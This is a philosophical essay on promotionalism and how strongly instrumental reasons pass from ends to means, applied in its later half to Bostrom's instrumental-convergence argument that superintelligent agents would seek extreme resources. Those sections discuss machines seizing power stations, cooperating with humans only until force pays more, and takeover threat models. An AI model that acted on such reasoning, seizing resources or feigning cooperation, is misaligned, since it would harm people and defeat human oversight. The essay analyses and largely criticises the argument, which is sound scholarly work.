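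This is a good argument against an arbitrary extra requirement, but it may not affect Kolodny's requirement. It is hard to imagine an action that itself raises the probability of an end by .99 and yet has no chance of helping to bring it about. If no such action is possible, "helping" can't be the x-factor in Alice's case.

The boxer example is more of a problem for the formulas philosophers use to define promotion, because *pr*(*G* | *A*) can be high merely because the action is a sign of success. Making promotion contrastive doesn't help, since the boxer is more likely to land a punch given that he makes the movement than given that he keeps still.

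Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take a second box as well. Players who take only the closed box usually find the million. But the box's contents are already fixed, so taking only that box arguably doesn't make the million more likely to be there, and Bedke concludes that doing so might not be the best means of getting rich.

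Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that anyone who agrees can replace the probability of an outcome given the action with the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent were to do the action. They don't choose between the two, because philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. But promotionalists seem to need the second for the boxer, who would land nothing by making the movement without throwing a punch.

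### Causing what would have happened anyway

An action can also cause an end without making it more likely, as with the doctor's unnecessary second drug and Julie's button. In both cases, even a slight drawback seemed reason enough not to act.

*Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* concludes from this that every reason has some weight, so there must be some weaker reason it could outweigh. Julie's supposed reason to push the button could not outweigh anything, so it is not a reason. Bedke replies that she has equally strong reasons to push and to do nothing, but the post treats replies like this as merely another way of saying that she has no reason to push.

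A reader commented under the post that the argument would prove too much. If two buttons would each give someone what she wants, a slight drawback to one is enough to decide against pushing it, yet she surely has a reason to push each. The reply was that she has a reason to push one or the other, but no separate reason to push either. This resembles Kiesewetter and Gertken's reason to take some means or other. For Julie, the corresponding reason would be to push the button or not push it, and she can't fail to comply with that.

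Fischer suggests why people nevertheless think that Julie promotes her goal. A man wants to read a letter today. He could fetch it from the post box, but if he doesn't, his wife will bring it to him. Fetching it changes how he comes to read the letter, but not whether he reads it. In ordinary life, causing something nearly always makes it more likely, so our intuitions may not tell us whether promoting a goal depends on causing it or on making it more likely. Fischer argues that someone who bases reasons on desires should care only about what makes a difference to whether the desires are satisfied. If the man also wanted to surprise his wife by fetching the post, how he got the letter would matter, but only because he had a second goal.

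Sharadin and Dellsén object that Fischer ties promotion too closely to reasons. Their objection may be fair if we want to know what the word "promote" means, but it doesn't help a promotionalist, who holds that promoting a goal always provides a reason. If Julie promotes her goal by pushing the button but has no reason to push it, promotionalism is false.

Causing an outcome also does not seem to be enough to promote it. Elson points out that anything a person does now is plausibly part of the causal chain leading to the heat death of the universe. But wanting the universe to end that way would not give someone a reason to pace the room.

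Requiring a difference in probability handles Julie's case, but the doctor's is harder. Bedke and Elson compare an action with the worst available option. If the doctor can withhold both drugs, giving both makes relief more likely than that option would, so it counts as promoting relief, yet the second drug still seems pointless. A contrastive account can explain why, since giving both drugs promotes relief compared with giving neither but not compared with giving only the first.

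### Goals that no action can make more likely

Sharadin imagines someone who wants to live forever and can take a pill that will give her another thousand years. He assumes that living forever is impossible, so her chance of it is zero with or without the pill. But her desire still seems to give her a reason to take the pill. Every purely probabilistic account of promotion rules this out, including the one in Lin's *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* (2018).

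Sharadin's other example is an agent who wants to have no desires. She can't satisfy that desire while she has it, but Buddhist training might reduce her desires from 511 to 499. He proposed that an action can promote a goal by improving its *fit* with the world, meaning how closely the world matches what the agent wants.

An action can promote a goal without making your situation fit the goal more closely. Suppose you want to go to the State Fair and your car has no petrol. Filling the tank promotes your goal, but sitting at home with a full tank is no closer to being at the fair than sitting at home with an empty one. Sharadin therefore allowed two ways of promoting a goal, improving the fit or raising the probability of success.

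This creates trouble when the two conflict. Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. She can swap them all for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. The swap makes complete success more likely, since otherwise she has no chance of getting 100, so it promotes her goal on the two-part account. Sharadin at first accepted a verdict like this, but he and Dellsén later called it absurd.

Their solution is to combine fit and probability in one measure. Let *F*(*o*, *G*) be a number between 0 and 1 for how well an outcome *o* fits the goal *G*, where 0 is complete frustration and 1 is complete satisfaction. The expected fit of an action *A* is then

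*EF*(*A*, *G*) = Σ *pr*(*o* | *A*) × *F*(*o*, *G*),

where the sum covers all the possible outcomes of the action. Doing *A* rather than *C* promotes the goal if and only if

*EF*(*A*, *G*) > *EF*(*C*, *G*).

The size of the difference can serve as the degree to which the goal is better promoted.

If fit is the fraction of the 100 bars that Annie ends up with, keeping her 49 bars has an expected fit of .49. Swapping them has an expected fit of (.01 × 1) + (.99 × 0) = .01, so the swap does not promote her goal. Suppose instead that she has 49 of the 100 lottery tickets and could exchange them for a single bar. Keeping the tickets has an expected fit of .49 and exchanging them .01, so she should keep them.

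#### Is there another goal nearby?

Defenders of probability can accept that the woman has a reason to take the life-extending pill but attribute it to a different desire. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, suggested that people with an impossible desire normally have a similar one they can satisfy. Someone who wants to live forever presumably also wants to live longer, and the pill makes that more likely.

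In *Checking the Neighborhood*, Sharadin (2016) replied that we would then have to explain why she has reason to want the second thing, and that the best explanation is that wanting it promotes the first. As Sharadin and Dellsén acknowledge, this assumes that she must have a reason for her second desire, and that reasons for desires work like reasons for actions. Elson's simpler explanation is that the two desires go together because they have a common source. People who want to live forever usually fear death or enjoy life, and either would also make them want another thousand years.

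Sharadin and Dellsén describe an ascetic who wants all his desires to go unsatisfied. This is impossible, because if they all went unsatisfied, this one would be satisfied. He can take a pill that will frustrate many of them. Lin tries to remove the second desire, for fewer of his desires to be satisfied, from the example. Lin supposes that the ascetic lacks this desire and that taking the pill is mildly unpleasant. Lin thinks that even the slightest unpleasantness would outweigh whatever favours the pill, and so that nothing favours it.

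Sharadin and Dellsén don't share this intuition. They also imagine a second pill that would frustrate all the same desires and one more. If the impossible desire gives no reasons, the ascetic has no more reason to take the second pill than the first. They find this result "bewildering", while Elson finds it "wholly natural".

Their remaining reply is that reasons from impossible goals might exist but always be outweighed by reasons from possible ones. This shows that a reason outweighed by every ordinary drawback may still have some weight. Such a reason could still settle the ascetic's choice between the two pills if nothing else did. Julie's supposed reason couldn't do even that, because she gets what she wants whichever way she chooses.

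#### Too much promotion

Elson's main criticism of fit is that it creates reasons to do pointless things. He imagines that he is in Montreal and wants to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has run out of fuel and he has only enough left to reach Saskatchewan. A world where he drives halfway seems to fit his goal better than one where he stays in Montreal, but he has no reason to drive halfway. Similarly, someone whose greatest wish is to visit another star might get a few hundred feet closer to one by taking the lift to the top of a university building, but it would be absurd to recommend the lift for that reason.

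Sharadin and Dellsén can avoid these results, because they allow fit to depend on how much the agent cares about complete success. If Elson wants the Pacific sunset or nothing, then every outcome that leaves him short of the coast can have a fit of 0, and driving to Saskatchewan promotes nothing. This also answers his complaint that the account leaves no room for goals that give all-or-nothing reasons. When partial success counts for nothing, the expected fit of an action is

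(*pr*(*G* | *A*) × 1) + ((1 − *pr*(*G* | *A*)) × 0) = *pr*(*G* | *A*),

and the account gives the same results as contrastive probability.

The drawback is that fit no longer explains very much on its own. To know whether a thousand extra years fit the goal of living forever, we have to know whether the agent cares about them. We can't count them as a fraction of the goal, since eternity has no thousand-year fraction. So the fit theorist and the probabilist both explain the reason to take the pill by the agent's interest in something less than living forever. The fit theorist treats that interest as part of the original goal, while the probabilist treats it as another goal.

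The revised account also loses one of fit's original attractions. Sharadin's first version compared the world after an action with the world before it, so the man who fetched his letter promoted his goal, even though he was certain to read it anyway. On the contrastive version, fetching the letter and waiting for it have the same expected fit, so fetching rather than waiting promotes nothing. If Fischer is right about the letter, this is an improvement.

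### Promoting and respecting

All these accounts assume that the right response to a goal is to bring it about, but some philosophers deny that this is the right response to everything of value. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon pointed out that a person who betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones would not show how much he valued friendship. Valuing friendship mostly involves being a good friend, which gives someone a reason not to betray the friend he has, even if betrayal would lead to more friendships.

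Elizabeth Anderson went further in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people properly value different things in different ways, for instance by loving, respecting or admiring them, and that most states of affairs matter only because we care about the people and things involved in them. On her view, a rational action adequately expresses such an attitude and need not maximize anything.

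If Scanlon and Anderson are right, not every reason is a reason to promote something. This is a serious objection to a theory like Schroeder's, which combines promotionalism with the view that all practical reasons are instrumental. According to Sharadin, Schroeder makes room for morality by allowing that some actions could promote anyone's goals, whatever they were, which would give everyone a reason to do them. Everyone might then have a reason not to betray a friend, but they would have it because loyalty served something else they wanted. Scanlon would presumably say that this explanation leaves out the friend.

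Promotionalism about instrumental reasons is a narrower view. As DiPaolo and Behrends observe, one can accept that an agent has a desire-based reason to do something if and only if it promotes one of her desires, without holding that all reasons are based on desires. Elson limits his principles to "promotional" reasons, and allows that there may be other kinds of reason not to shoot a man who will be dead by the end of the century anyway. Respect can also supply the goals that instrumental reasons serve. For example, someone who wants to honour a dead friend by speaking at the funeral has an instrumental reason to find out when it is.

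Anderson's view gives some grounds for doubting that promoting a goal always counts in favour of a means. Suppose a man wants his sick mother to have company because he loves her, and the most reliable way to arrange it is to pay an actor to impersonate him. Hiring the actor would promote his goal, but Anderson might deny that this counts in favour of it, because the deception doesn't express love. A promotionalist could reply that there is a reason to hire the actor and a stronger reason not to deceive her, or that the man's real goal is to keep her company himself. The first reply is open to the same doubts as the claim that a headache is a reason to launch a missile. The second is plausible here, but it would be less plausible if we had to redescribe someone's goal whenever an effective means seemed wrong.

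These objections don't refute Bostrom's conclusion about resources, since he needs only the claim about instrumental reasons. The machine that calculates pi could still have an instrumental reason to take a hospital's computers, even if respect for the patients gives it a reason not to.

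## The argument from promotion to convergent reasons

Bostrom defends his conclusion about resources with examples and never sets it out premise by premise. Sharadin does this for him:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
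3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

The first premise applies promotionalism to one kind of action. The argument needs only half of promotionalism, the claim that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, so one could accept the argument and still think that some instrumental reasons come from elsewhere. Raz would reject the premise because he denies that a worthless goal gives anyone a reason to do anything. Sharadin accepts it and argues against the second premise.

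The conclusion follows from the premises. Bostrom claims only that agents would have this reason "in many situations", so it is fairest to read the second premise and the conclusion with the same restriction.

### Why the conclusion seems automatic

On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success above the baseline by any amount. Suppose a machine has a .9 chance of proving a theorem if it leaves a power station alone, and a .900001 chance if it takes the station over. Taking it over promotes the goal, so the machine has an instrumental reason to do it. The harm to everyone who needs the electricity may outweigh this reason but doesn't remove it. If the machine had a hundred goals, it would still have the reason as long as taking over the station promoted one of them. Sharadin leaves aside how strong such reasons are, though he suspects they are usually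 extremely weak.

Some baselines make the second premise even easier to satisfy. On Elson's account, an action promotes a goal if the agent could have done something worse for it. Nearly every agent could do something worse for its goals than gather resources, such as destroying itself immediately, so the second premise becomes close to trivial. Sharadin suggests in a footnote that Elson's account would undermine Bostrom's argument, because gathering extreme levels of resources will rarely be better than everything else an agent could do. But as Elson states the account, the action has to be better than only one alternative. The account is still a problem for Bostrom because it makes other claims trivial too. It implies that the man who wanted to double his money promoted that goal by giving half of it away, so agents would also have convergent reasons to part with resources.

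### Why resources seem to help with almost anything

Sharadin gives the example of energy, which an agent can use directly or sell to buy something more useful. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose work Bostrom built on, made the general claim that almost any goal "can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", meaning space, time, matter and free energy (quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*). Bostrom adds that resources would become very easy to collect. Once an agent could build a space probe that copied itself, launching a single successful one might be enough to colonise much of the observable universe, so it could be worth doing even if the extra matter were only marginally useful.

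There is also a simple proof that more resources can't hurt. Let *S* be the set of strategies that an agent can follow with its present resources, and *S*′ the set it could follow with more. Assume that the extra resources only add strategies, so that the agent can still do everything it could do before, with the same chance of success, by leaving them unused. Then *S*′ contains everything in *S*, and

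max *pr*(*G* | *s*) for *s* in *S*′ ≥ max *pr*(*G* | *s*) for *s* in *S*.

Suppose a machine has two ways of proving its theorem, with chances of success of .6 and .8, and more computers would make a third way possible. If the third has a chance of .9, the machine's best chance rises from .8 to .9. If the third has a chance of .7, the machine can ignore it, and its best chance stays at .8. Whatever the goal is, adding an option can't lower the best chance.

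The statistician I. J. Good applied the same reasoning to information. He proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney proves two more general results. He compares the lotteries (assignments of probabilities to the possible outcomes) that an agent could bring about from two positions. Suppose the first position offers every lottery that the second does and at least one more. Tarsney models an agent whose goals we don't know as an agent with random goals. Such an agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second, though it may turn out to have no use for the extra lotteries.

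His other result requires that the first position let the agent adjust any lottery available from the second slightly in any direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the first position, because it can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power can improve an agent's position in this way, but he admits that it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that they help with every end.

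### What more options do not guarantee

The proof shows that an agent's best chance cannot fall, but the second premise requires it to rise. If the third way of proving the theorem has only a .7 chance of success, getting more computers does not change the machine's best chance, so getting them rather than doing without them promotes nothing.

A model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) shows the difference. It divides a universe into regions. The agent cares how some regions turn out but is indifferent to one, which might be where humans live. Sometimes the agent can collect resources there and later recover what it used to get them, as when someone uses energy to make solar panels and later gets it back. The paper calls this a "cheap lunch". If a cheap lunch is available and doesn't tie up anything the agent needs elsewhere, at least one of the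 agent's best strategies includes taking it. But another, equally good strategy might leave the region alone. Every best strategy includes taking something from the region only if the resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them.

"Something" might still be a small amount. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more extreme result by giving the agent a goal that more resources can always advance. Each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a digit gives it one unit of energy, and changing a zero to a one uses one unit. If the other regions contain at least as many zeros as the region it doesn't care about has digits, every best strategy burns all of that region's digits or all but one, because the agent can use nearly every unit of energy to make another one.

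Bostrom argues that an agent with even a modest goal could always use more resources. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips might finish them and then use further resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It could keep checking, and each check would make it slightly more certain of success. This is an ingenious way to get from the claim that more resources cannot lower the chance of success to the claim that they raise it, but Bostrom allows that it works only if acquiring the resources has no relevant drawback and the agent has nothing better to do.

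The downsides of acquiring resources matter because the second premise is about acquiring them, not having them. Suppose that having more computers would raise the machine's chance of proving the theorem from .8 to .9, but that an attempt to get them has a one in four chance of failing and leaving the machine unable to prove anything. If it makes the attempt, its chance of proving the theorem is .75 × .9 = .675, which is lower than the .8 it has with its current computers.

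Gallow accepts that abilities are never bad to have if they cost nothing, but thinks this is true only because of what "cost nothing" means. The same is true of free birthday candles, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile them. In practice, even extra options can have drawbacks. It takes longer to choose from a long menu than a short one, and people may resent someone who has more options than they do.

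A defender of Bostrom could reply that these costs will shrink as agents become more capable. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that its costs are low without knowing something about its desires. This seems right for some costs. If an agent wanted the other planets to stay untouched, sending probes to them would be costly for it, however little energy the probes used. But better technology would also reduce the risk of failure, and that risk is a cost for nearly any agent that has something to achieve.

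Acquiring resources also usually closes off some options while opening others, so that neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other. Tarsney shows that which position is better can then depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding it, over the second, where its chance of avoiding it is at most 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

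The proof also assumes that an agent with unused resources is as well off as one that never had them, but other agents can make this false. A family known to be rich has more options than a poor one, but its members are also more likely to be kidnapped for ransom. Bostrom acknowledges that if a superintelligent agent might have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

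However, power need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's. In a world with many strong agents, seeking more power may be too risky to be worthwhile. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have given up hardly any options to get there.

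### The same argument for kinder conclusions

Philosophers have usually used arguments of this kind to reach more welcome conclusions. Kant's argument for helping others and Rawls's theory of primary goods both rely on the idea that people have reason to want certain things whatever their goals are. Sharadin adds three more recent examples. The first is Christine Korsgaard's argument that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and that anyone who acts at all is therefore committed to morality. The second is Schroeder's explanation of moral reasons. The third comes from epistemic instrumentalists, who think that reasons for belief are a kind of instrumental reason. They say that people should believe what the evidence supports because this helps with almost any goal.

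The starting points of these arguments are often close to Bostrom's. Rawls too thinks that people want all-purpose resources, and his primary goods include income and wealth. His conclusion is benign because the people in his thought experiment have to agree on principles of justice without knowing their own idea of a good life. Each of them therefore has reason to choose principles that guarantee everyone an acceptable share. Korsgaard starts from an agent that values its capacity to have goals. Such an agent has a reason to stay alive, which is the first item on Bostrom's list, but she needs a further and more controversial step to reach morality.

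Epistemic instrumentalism shows how hard it can be to find something that serves almost every goal. Hardly anyone cares what percentage of the world's population is singing in falsetto right now, and people reading a crime novel would rather not know how it ends. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper point out in *Instrumental reasons for belief* that many philosophers still think our beliefs about such things should respect the evidence. People's actual aims seem too few to explain this.

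One solution is to base reasons for belief on the aims that people should have. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper combine this with Kolodny's transmission principle, so that a reason to find out the truth about something becomes a reason to believe what the evidence supports. Bostrom can't use this solution, because his argument has to work for machines with goals that there is no reason to have.

The form of the argument supports benign conclusions as well as it supports the dangerous one. If we replace "acquire extreme levels of physical resources" with "cooperate with human beings", the argument is just as valid. The second premise also remains plausible, at least if we compare cooperating with doing nothing. A machine could have convergent reasons both to trade with people and to take what they own.

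Waser and Hall expected intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are so useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that in their model an agent will cooperate only while it gains more that way than it could by force. Bostrom likewise warns that a machine calculating pi might serve human welfare while that was the best way to get more digits, then destroy people once it expected that to yield more. Arbital makes the underlying point that a strategy that helps with most goals is not convergent in its sense if another strategy would help more. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but if someone else will sell you one for $400, you will probably buy that instead.

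This is a good reply to Waser and Hall, but it also applies to seizing resources, which has to be a better option than trading for them. Whether it is depends on how powerful the agent is. Kant's argument, on the common interpretation, works only for agents with limited powers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect cooperation to break down when a machine is much more powerful than all of humanity. So if the dangerous conclusion holds, it holds because of an assumption about power that isn't among the argument's premises.

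### From having a reason to causing a catastrophe

Even if almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources, it doesn't follow that any agent will. Thorstad names the two claims into which he divides Bostrom's thesis and adds a stronger third:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
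- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

The conclusion of Sharadin's reconstruction belongs with the first of these. Promotionalism lets us infer an agent's reasons from what raises its chances of achieving its goals, but it doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. The words "extreme levels" describe what the agent has a reason to do, not how far it is likely to go, so the conclusion isn't Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though it can sound like it. To reach Goal Pursuit, we would also have to assume that agents notice this reason and act on it, and that they don't usually have better reasons to do something else.

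Moving from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still. Thorstad uses money as an example. Most people, including him, pursue it to the extent of very much hoping to be paid every month. Far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take over the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people in other states.

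People who accept Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often argue that artificial agents will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad objects that slight misalignment would not be enough. A machine that valued people's drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous in the relevant way, it would have to care far too little about humanity losing power, or care so much about something else that achieving it could outweigh that loss.

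The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a machine of this kind, whose designers ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible and which gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, which said that it would not do this because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that capable systems are unlikely to interpret their instructions so crudely. The answer suggests that the model understood what people who want to cure cancer care about. It is much weaker evidence of what a powerful agent would do, because a model may not act the way it says it would in an imaginary case. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows for a machine that understands why people object to the tumours and goes ahead anyway.

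It may not take a wide range of agents to cause a catastrophe, either. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But the argument from promotion doesn't give any probability of this, because an agent can have a reason to take over the power station and still be certain not to do it.

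## How strong a convergent reason is

According to promotionalism, a machine has a reason to take over a power station if doing so makes the machine even slightly more likely to succeed. The view does not specify how strong that reason is, which matters whenever there is also a reason against the takeover.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove a theorem, and let *g* be the weight of that goal. Its chance of proving the theorem is .200 if it seeks no resources, .990 if it seeks moderate resources and .991 if it seeks extreme resources. These invented figures allow for the risk that an attempt to acquire resources goes wrong.

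According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, transmission principles differ over how much of the reason for an end passes to a means: all of it, an amount proportional to other factors, or just some unspecified amount. Full strength seems too much, because if moderate and extreme acquisition both inherited all of *g*, the machine would have equally strong reasons for them, even though one works slightly better. Professor Procrastinate's reason to accept the invitation likewise seems weaker than his reason to write the review. But if we know only that a means inherits some reason, we can't weigh that reason against the means' drawbacks.

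### Measuring the rise in probability

Bedke proposes that the strength of the reason for an action is the weight of the end multiplied by how much the action raises the end's probability above the worst the agent could do. If *W* is the worst option, the strength of the reason for *A* is

*w*(*A*) = *g* × (*pr*(*G* | *A*) − *pr*(*G* | *W*)).

Bedke leaves open whether desires or something else gives an end its weight. Someone who agreed with Raz would presumably set *g* at zero for a worthless goal, so the machine would have no reason to acquire anything. A promotionalist can let *g* stand for how much the goal matters to the machine.

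The machine's worst option is to acquire nothing, so its reason for moderate acquisition has a strength of *g* × (.990 − .200) = .790*g*, and its reason for extreme acquisition has a strength of *g* × (.991 − .200) = .791*g*. If extreme acquisition has an extra cost *c*, the machine has more reason to choose it only if

.791*g* − *c* > .790*g*,

which means that *c* must be less than .001*g*. Any cost above that reverses the choice.

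Bedke accounts for risks with "anti-ends", things there is ultimate reason against. An anti-end passes negative weight to whatever makes it more likely. Suppose extreme acquisition has a .1 chance of causing a blackout, the other options have no chance of causing one, and a blackout has a negative weight of size *h*. Extreme acquisition then loses .1*h*, so moderate acquisition is better if *h* is more than .01*g*, a hundredth of the weight of the proof. Bedke also allows for anti-ends that work as constraints, which no amount of ordinary weight can offset.

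In the missile-defence case, the second interceptor raises the chance of stopping the warhead from .5 to .75, so the reason to use it has a strength of .25*g*. The electromagnetic pulse raises the chance to .7, so the reason to use it has a strength of .2*g*. If we measured strength by the chance of helping, the reason to use the pulse would be stronger instead.

The pulse does well on that measure because the measure fully counts cases where the pulse disables a warhead that the first interceptor would have hit anyway. These are half the cases where the pulse works, so its .4 chance of helping raises the probability by only .2. The measure could overrate extreme resources in the same way. If a machine seized a thousand computers and used all of them in its proof, each would have helped, even if ten would have been enough.

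### What a common baseline leaves unchanged

Bedke's choice of baseline affects how strong each reason appears, but it does not affect which is stronger. If *B* is any number that we subtract from the probability of success for every option, then for any two options *A* and *C*,

*g* × (*pr*(*G* | *A*) − *B*) − *g* × (*pr*(*G* | *C*) − *B*) = *g* × (*pr*(*G* | *A*) − *pr*(*G* | *C*)).

The baseline cancels out. For the theorem-proving machine, three different baselines give these strengths:

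| Common baseline | No resources | Moderate resources | Extreme resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .200*g* | .990*g* | .991*g* |
| .200 (the worst option) | 0 | .790*g* | .791*g* |
| .900 | −.700*g* | .090*g* | .091*g* |

Extreme acquisition is ahead of moderate acquisition by .001*g* in every row, so the same drawbacks reverse the choice in each. But the ratio between the strengths of two reasons depends heavily on the baseline, so it means little to say that one of these reasons is several times as strong as another. If the baseline were .9899, the machine's reason for extreme acquisition would be eleven times as strong as its reason for moderate acquisition (.0011*g* against .0001*g*), although the advantage would still be only .001*g*.

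The result depends on using the same baseline for every option. Suppose the machine is going to acquire moderate resources, and would otherwise acquire none. If we compare each option with what the machine would do instead, the baseline for moderate acquisition is .200, which gives a reason of .790*g*, and the baseline for extreme acquisition is .990, which gives a reason of only .001*g*. Moderate acquisition then seems to have far more in its favour, even though it is slightly less likely to succeed. Bedke objects to shifting baselines because they skew comparisons in this way.

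Comparing each option with the average of the others causes a subtler distortion. It keeps the three options in the right order, but the baseline is .595 for extreme acquisition and .5955 for moderate acquisition, so extreme acquisition is ahead by .0015*g*. A drawback of .0012*g* to extreme acquisition would no longer reverse the choice, although the chances of success have not changed.

### The likelihood ratio

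Stegenga measures strength differently, by asking how much more common a means is among people who achieve a goal than among people who do not. The likelihood ratio is

*LR* = *pr*(*A* | *G*) / *pr*(*A* | not *G*).

When the ratio is above 1, some reason passes from the end to the means, and more passes when the ratio is higher. Suppose 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60% of people who don't. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so the reason to lose weight provides a moderate reason to exercise.

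Stegenga prefers this to the simpler test of whether *pr*(*G* | *A*) is greater than *pr*(*G*), that is, whether the action raises the probability of the goal. But Bayes' theorem shows that the two tests always agree about whether there is a reason. The theorem gives

*pr*(*A* | *G*) = *pr*(*G* | *A*) × *pr*(*A*) / *pr*(*G*),

and a matching equation for not *G*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *pr*(*A*) and leaves

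*LR* = [*pr*(*G* | *A*) / *pr*(not *G* | *A*)] ÷ [*pr*(*G*) / *pr*(not *G*)].

The first bracket is the odds of success given the action, and the second is the odds beforehand, so the likelihood ratio is the number by which the action multiplies the odds. Odds go up exactly when probabilities do, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the action raises the probability of the goal. The two tests always give the same result if they use the same probabilities and the ratio is defined.

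Stegenga's lottery example seems to show a conflict between them. In the example, 0.1% of rich people got rich by winning the lottery, and 30% of people who are not rich have bought tickets. Stegenga divides 0.001 by 0.3 to get a ratio of about 0.0033, and concludes that wanting to get rich gives no reason to buy a ticket. But Stegenga also accepts that buying a ticket very slightly raises the probability of getting rich. By Bayes' theorem, these two claims can't both be right.

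The mistake is in the figure of .001, which is the proportion of rich people who *won* the lottery. The formula requires the proportion who *bought tickets*, including those who lost. If 30% of the other rich people bought tickets, the correct proportion is .001 + (.999 × .3) = .3007, and the ratio is .3007/.3, or about 1.002. So there is a very slight reason to buy a ticket, which the price of the ticket could easily outweigh. This result seems reasonable, and it agrees with the simpler test.

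The likelihood ratio and Bedke's measure can still give different results for how strong a reason is. In another of Stegenga's examples, people with doctorates from top-ranked universities get 98% of tenure-track jobs in philosophy but only .1% of all other jobs. The likelihood ratio is 980, which Stegenga describes as a sign of "practical necessity". But if only one job in 10,000 is a tenure-track job in philosophy, such a doctorate raises the probability of having one from .0001 to about .09. Exercise, with its ratio of 1.33, would raise a .5 chance of losing weight to about .57. The two rises are similar, although the first ratio is more than 700 times the second.

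The likelihood ratio depends on how likely the agent is to take the means. Stegenga argues that it doesn't, because *pr*(*A*) cancels out, but *pr*(*G*) remains, and it depends on what the agent is likely to do. Suppose the theorem-proving machine will acquire either moderate resources or none. If both are equally likely, the ratio for acquiring moderate resources is about 67. If the machine has a .99 chance of acquiring them, the ratio falls to about 1.8, although the resources would be just as useful. The likelihood ratio therefore has the same drawback that Kolodny found in the simpler test.

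A means that is certain to work causes another problem, because nobody who takes it fails and the ratio requires dividing by zero. One of Stegenga's solutions is to subtract the two likelihoods instead. For a light switch that is certain to work, this gives the probability that someone flipped the switch given that the room is lit. But suppose a room has two such switches and its owner nearly always uses the left one. The owner would then have a much stronger reason to use the left switch than the right, which seems wrong. (Stegenga's other solution is to deny that any means is ever quite certain to work.)

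For the theorem-proving machine, the likelihood ratio ranks the options in the same order as Bedke's measure. The odds of success are 99 to 1 with moderate resources and about 110 to 1 with extreme resources, so the ratio for extreme acquisition is about 11% higher. The extra .001 of probability therefore counts for more than it does on Bedke's measure. The effect is greater near certainty, since raising the probability from .990 to .9999 multiplies the odds by 101. A machine that kept checking its paperclips could keep having substantial reasons to check them again. But Stegenga does not say how to weigh a likelihood ratio against an option's drawbacks. Bedke's measure makes this easy, because a .001 chance of achieving a goal of weight *g* is worth .001*g*.

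### Whether strength is proportional to promotion

If *g* is the strength of a desire, Bedke's formula is a version of proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the action promotes that desire. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) rejects proportionalism, although he thinks all reasons depend on desires.

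He wants to explain moral reasons, such as everyone's reason not to torture children, by showing that acting morally promotes every possible desire at least a little. To make that plausible, he argues that you have a reason to do whatever promotes one of your desires, even very slightly. Suppose you want to be home by six. One route is ugly but will get you there in time. A second route is prettier but has only a 1% chance of getting you there in time, and a third is just as pretty as the second but has no chance. You should take the second route rather than the third, so your desire to be home by six gives you some reason to take it.

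On a proportional measure, though, a 1% chance gives a reason of only .01*g*. If acting morally promoted most desires that slightly, people's reason not to torture children would be about as weak as their reason to take a road that will almost certainly make them late. Schroeder avoids this result by denying that slight promotion always gives a slight reason.

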